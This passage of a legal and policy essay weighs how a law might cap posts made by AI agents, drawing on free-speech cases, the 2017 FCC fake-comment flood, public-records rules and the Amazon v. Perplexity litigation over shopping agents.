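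To enforce any rule on pooling, officials would need to know who lent to whom, and for a union or a protest group, that record would be close to a membership list. In NAACP v. Alabama (1958), the Supreme Court unanimously refused to let Alabama obtain the names of the civil rights group's members, because some members had been threatened and others had lost their jobs after being exposed. Anonymous serial numbers might help here too, if members could pass some of theirs to the union, but that would also make the numbers easy to sell.

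Legislators would also have to decide how much organisations may say in their own right. If a company counts as one principal with 50 posts a day, its owner can set up 99 more companies and have 5,000. To prevent this, legislators would need to treat companies under common control as one, as American election law does when it applies donation limits to political committees set up by the same corporation or union. If a union with 50,000 members counts as one principal, each member's share is a thousandth of a post a day, while an allowance for each member would give the union 2.5 million posts. To choose a figure between those extremes, the legislature would have to decide how much a union should be able to say compared with a company or a single citizen. American courts have said the Constitution leaves judgments of this kind to voters.

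Marketing agencies are a simpler case because an agency that runs bots for 300 clients speaks for 300 principals, and the law can count each client separately as long as the agency keeps records.

### Disability, translation and replies

A person who dictates posts, or writes them with an eye tracker, composes each one herself, so her speech isn't automated. The difficulty arises when a person struggles to approve each item. Someone who writes ten words a minute with an eye tracker needs three minutes for a 30-word reply and five hours for 100 of them, which would take 75 minutes at 40 words a minute. If she gives an agent standing instructions instead, law A stops her at 50 replies, and the state's usual answer, that she can type the rest, is a poor one.

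An exemption for disabled users would cover her, but the state would have to decide who qualifies. Requiring medical proof would make her disclose her condition in order to speak, while accepting a simple declaration would let any spammer willing to lie claim the exemption. A higher cap for everyone would avoid having to decide who qualifies, but it would let more machine-generated speech through.

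Translation is easier to exempt. A legal-aid group that posts a notice in 12 languages would use 12 of its 50 posts, although most readers will read only one version. The law could count an original and its linked translations as one post, with at most one version per language. An official could check this without judging the message, and the one-per-language limit would stop a spammer from claiming 10,000 English paraphrases as translations.

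Private replies fall outside law A, which covers public posts, and outside law B if the recipient wrote first. Public replies are a harder case. A tenant who asks the organiser's agent a question in a forum wants an answer there, and exempting direct replies would be consistent with the robocall laws, which depend on what the recipient has agreed to. But a firm could set up accounts to ask its own agents questions, so the exemption would have to exclude exchanges between accounts belonging to the same principal, and someone would again have to know which accounts those are.

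### Comments, petitions, records requests and lawsuits

A state has more freedom to limit volume in channels it runs itself. The best-known American flood came in 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. It received more than 22 million comments, and in 2021 the New York attorney general reported that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Broadband companies had paid for a campaign that produced 8.5 million comments for repeal under the names of real people, most of whom had not consented. A 19-year-old college student used software to file 7.7 million comments against repeal under invented names and addresses.

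A limit of one comment per name would have stopped almost none of the fake comments, since nearly every one carried a different name. Federal law does not require commenters to prove who they are. Counting people rather than names would have required some kind of credential, or at least a confirmed email address or phone number, though these are much easier to fake in bulk than a credential.

The 2017 comments were mostly copies or close variants, so software could group them. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, showed that language models would make such grouping harder. He used one to write 1,001 distinct comments on an Idaho health-care proposal and filed them on a federal website, where they made up more than half of the comments received. People he asked to tell them from human comments did no better than chance. He then told the agency what he had done and withdrew the comments.

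The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, issued recommendations on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments in June 2021. It advised agencies to use software that finds duplicates and said they could publish a single example of a mass comment. It also advised them to flag or separately store comments they identify as computer-generated, and to give people a way to object to comments filed in their names. The recommendations treat the problem as one of sorting and do not cap the number of comments. This approach suits rulemaking law, which requires agencies to respond to the significant points raised, not to each person who raises them. Its weakness is that a person or program must still look through 10,000 differently worded comments to find that they all make the same point.

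The Constitution requires less of the government than those statutes do. Minnesota once required its public colleges to discuss policy with representatives chosen by the teachers' union, which excluded Leon Knight and other nonunion teachers from the meetings. In Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight (1984), the Supreme Court ruled against them 6 to 3. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that the rights to speak and petition do not "require government policymakers to listen or respond". She reasoned that government would probably grind to a halt if the Constitution dictated whom it had to hear, because it makes so many decisions.

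The right to petition therefore doesn't entitle people to a hearing for everything they send, and a city may limit each resident to one 500-word comment. Knight doesn't allow the city to discard only the comments that criticise the mayor, or to punish people for sending them. It also doesn't settle whether a city may refuse a resident's single comment because an agent wrote it. That refusal would do little to reduce the clerk's workload and would fall hardest on residents who write poorly or in another language.

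Other official channels already limit volume. Petitions are measured by how many people sign, so the danger is false signatures. In 2016 the British Parliament's staff removed about 77,000 suspect signatures from a petition of more than four million that called for a second referendum on leaving the European Union.

Illinois lets public bodies reply more slowly to people who file many public records requests. Someone who files 50 requests with one public body in a year, 15 in a month or seven in a week becomes a "recurrent requester", and the body then has 21 business days to reply instead of five. News organisations and some nonprofits are exempt when they are gathering news or doing research. An agent that files eight requests with one body in an afternoon would trigger the rule for its user. The rule seems a fair model for agents generally, because it delays heavy users' requests without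 refusing them.

Courts charge filing fees but waive them for people who can't pay, which weakens the main objection to a price, that it excludes the poor. In 1989 the Supreme Court withdrew part of this waiver from Jessie McDonald, who had filed 73 times since 1971. With an AI agent, he could have filed that many times in a morning. The Court said every filing uses some of its limited resources, "no matter how repetitious or frivolous", but McDonald could still file if he paid.

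### Sites that refuse agents

A site owner may not want agents at all. Perplexity, an AI company, sells a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep its agents out of the Amazon store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to attach an identifier that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant, and Amazon sued in November 2025 under federal and Californian anti-hacking laws.

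In March 2026 a federal trial judge barred Perplexity's AI assistant from Amazon's systems while the case continued. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that, in the judge's view, a customer's permission did not override Amazon's refusal. On 4 August the federal appeals court for the western states lifted the ban. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's reasoning that however advanced the assistant is, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the customer was the one who gained access. The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users of agents to criminal charges. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had asked the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws, according to the institute's statement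 *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

On 18 August Amazon asked for a rehearing by a larger panel (FindLaw, 2026), but on 10 September the appeals court left its ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)). The case went back to the trial court. Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law, as Constantin (2026) describes in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. Amazon also accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges. The day before the filing, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing either.

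The change of strategy follows a footnote in the August opinion that left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. If that approach succeeds, a social network could ban users from posting through agents and close the accounts of those who do. Eric Goldman, who published McCarthy's article on his blog, adds that contract claims could expose users to lawsuits, because few people check the terms of every site they visit.

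The ruling applied two hacking statutes to shopping, and the judges said they were not creating a general law of agents. Its reasoning still helps opponents of a cap. If the customer is the one who shops when her agent shops, she is arguably also the one who speaks when it speaks. The same reasoning supports counting by principal, since it treats 100 agents as 100 tools in one person's hands. The dispute also shows how hard it would be to enforce any count when companies have commercial reasons not to identify their agents.

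### When a cap on agents becomes a cap on the person

Counting posts by principal is the hardest method to evade, but American judges would notice that it also looks the most like equalization. It gives the firm and the organiser 50 posts each, however many people want to read them.

Protecting listeners is a better rationale for limiting agents' speech than equalizing voices, because a reader's time is equally scarce whether a person, a script or an agent fills it. This rationale supports limits where the burden falls on listeners, such as a cap each person sets on unrequested messages, a forum's limit on posts in one thread, or a council's rule for its own comment process. None of these limits requires counting everything a person's agents have said that day.

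A general cap of the kind in law A does need that total, and its effect depends on how much of a person's speech goes through agents. A retired activist who types 96 comments in an eight-hour day reaches 146 if an agent adds 50. A nurse who types at the same pace but has only half an hour reaches 56, six of her own and 50 from the agent. Without agents, the activist loses a third of her output and the nurse loses nine-tenths. For the nurse, a cap on agents is already close to a cap on what she can say in public, and the same will be true of more people as they hand over more of their correspondence.

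A legislature could instead cap each speaker at about 960 posts a day, roughly the most that one person could check. That cap would not restrict anyone who reads her agent's posts before they go out, but it would let 180 companies send a combined 172,800 posts a day.
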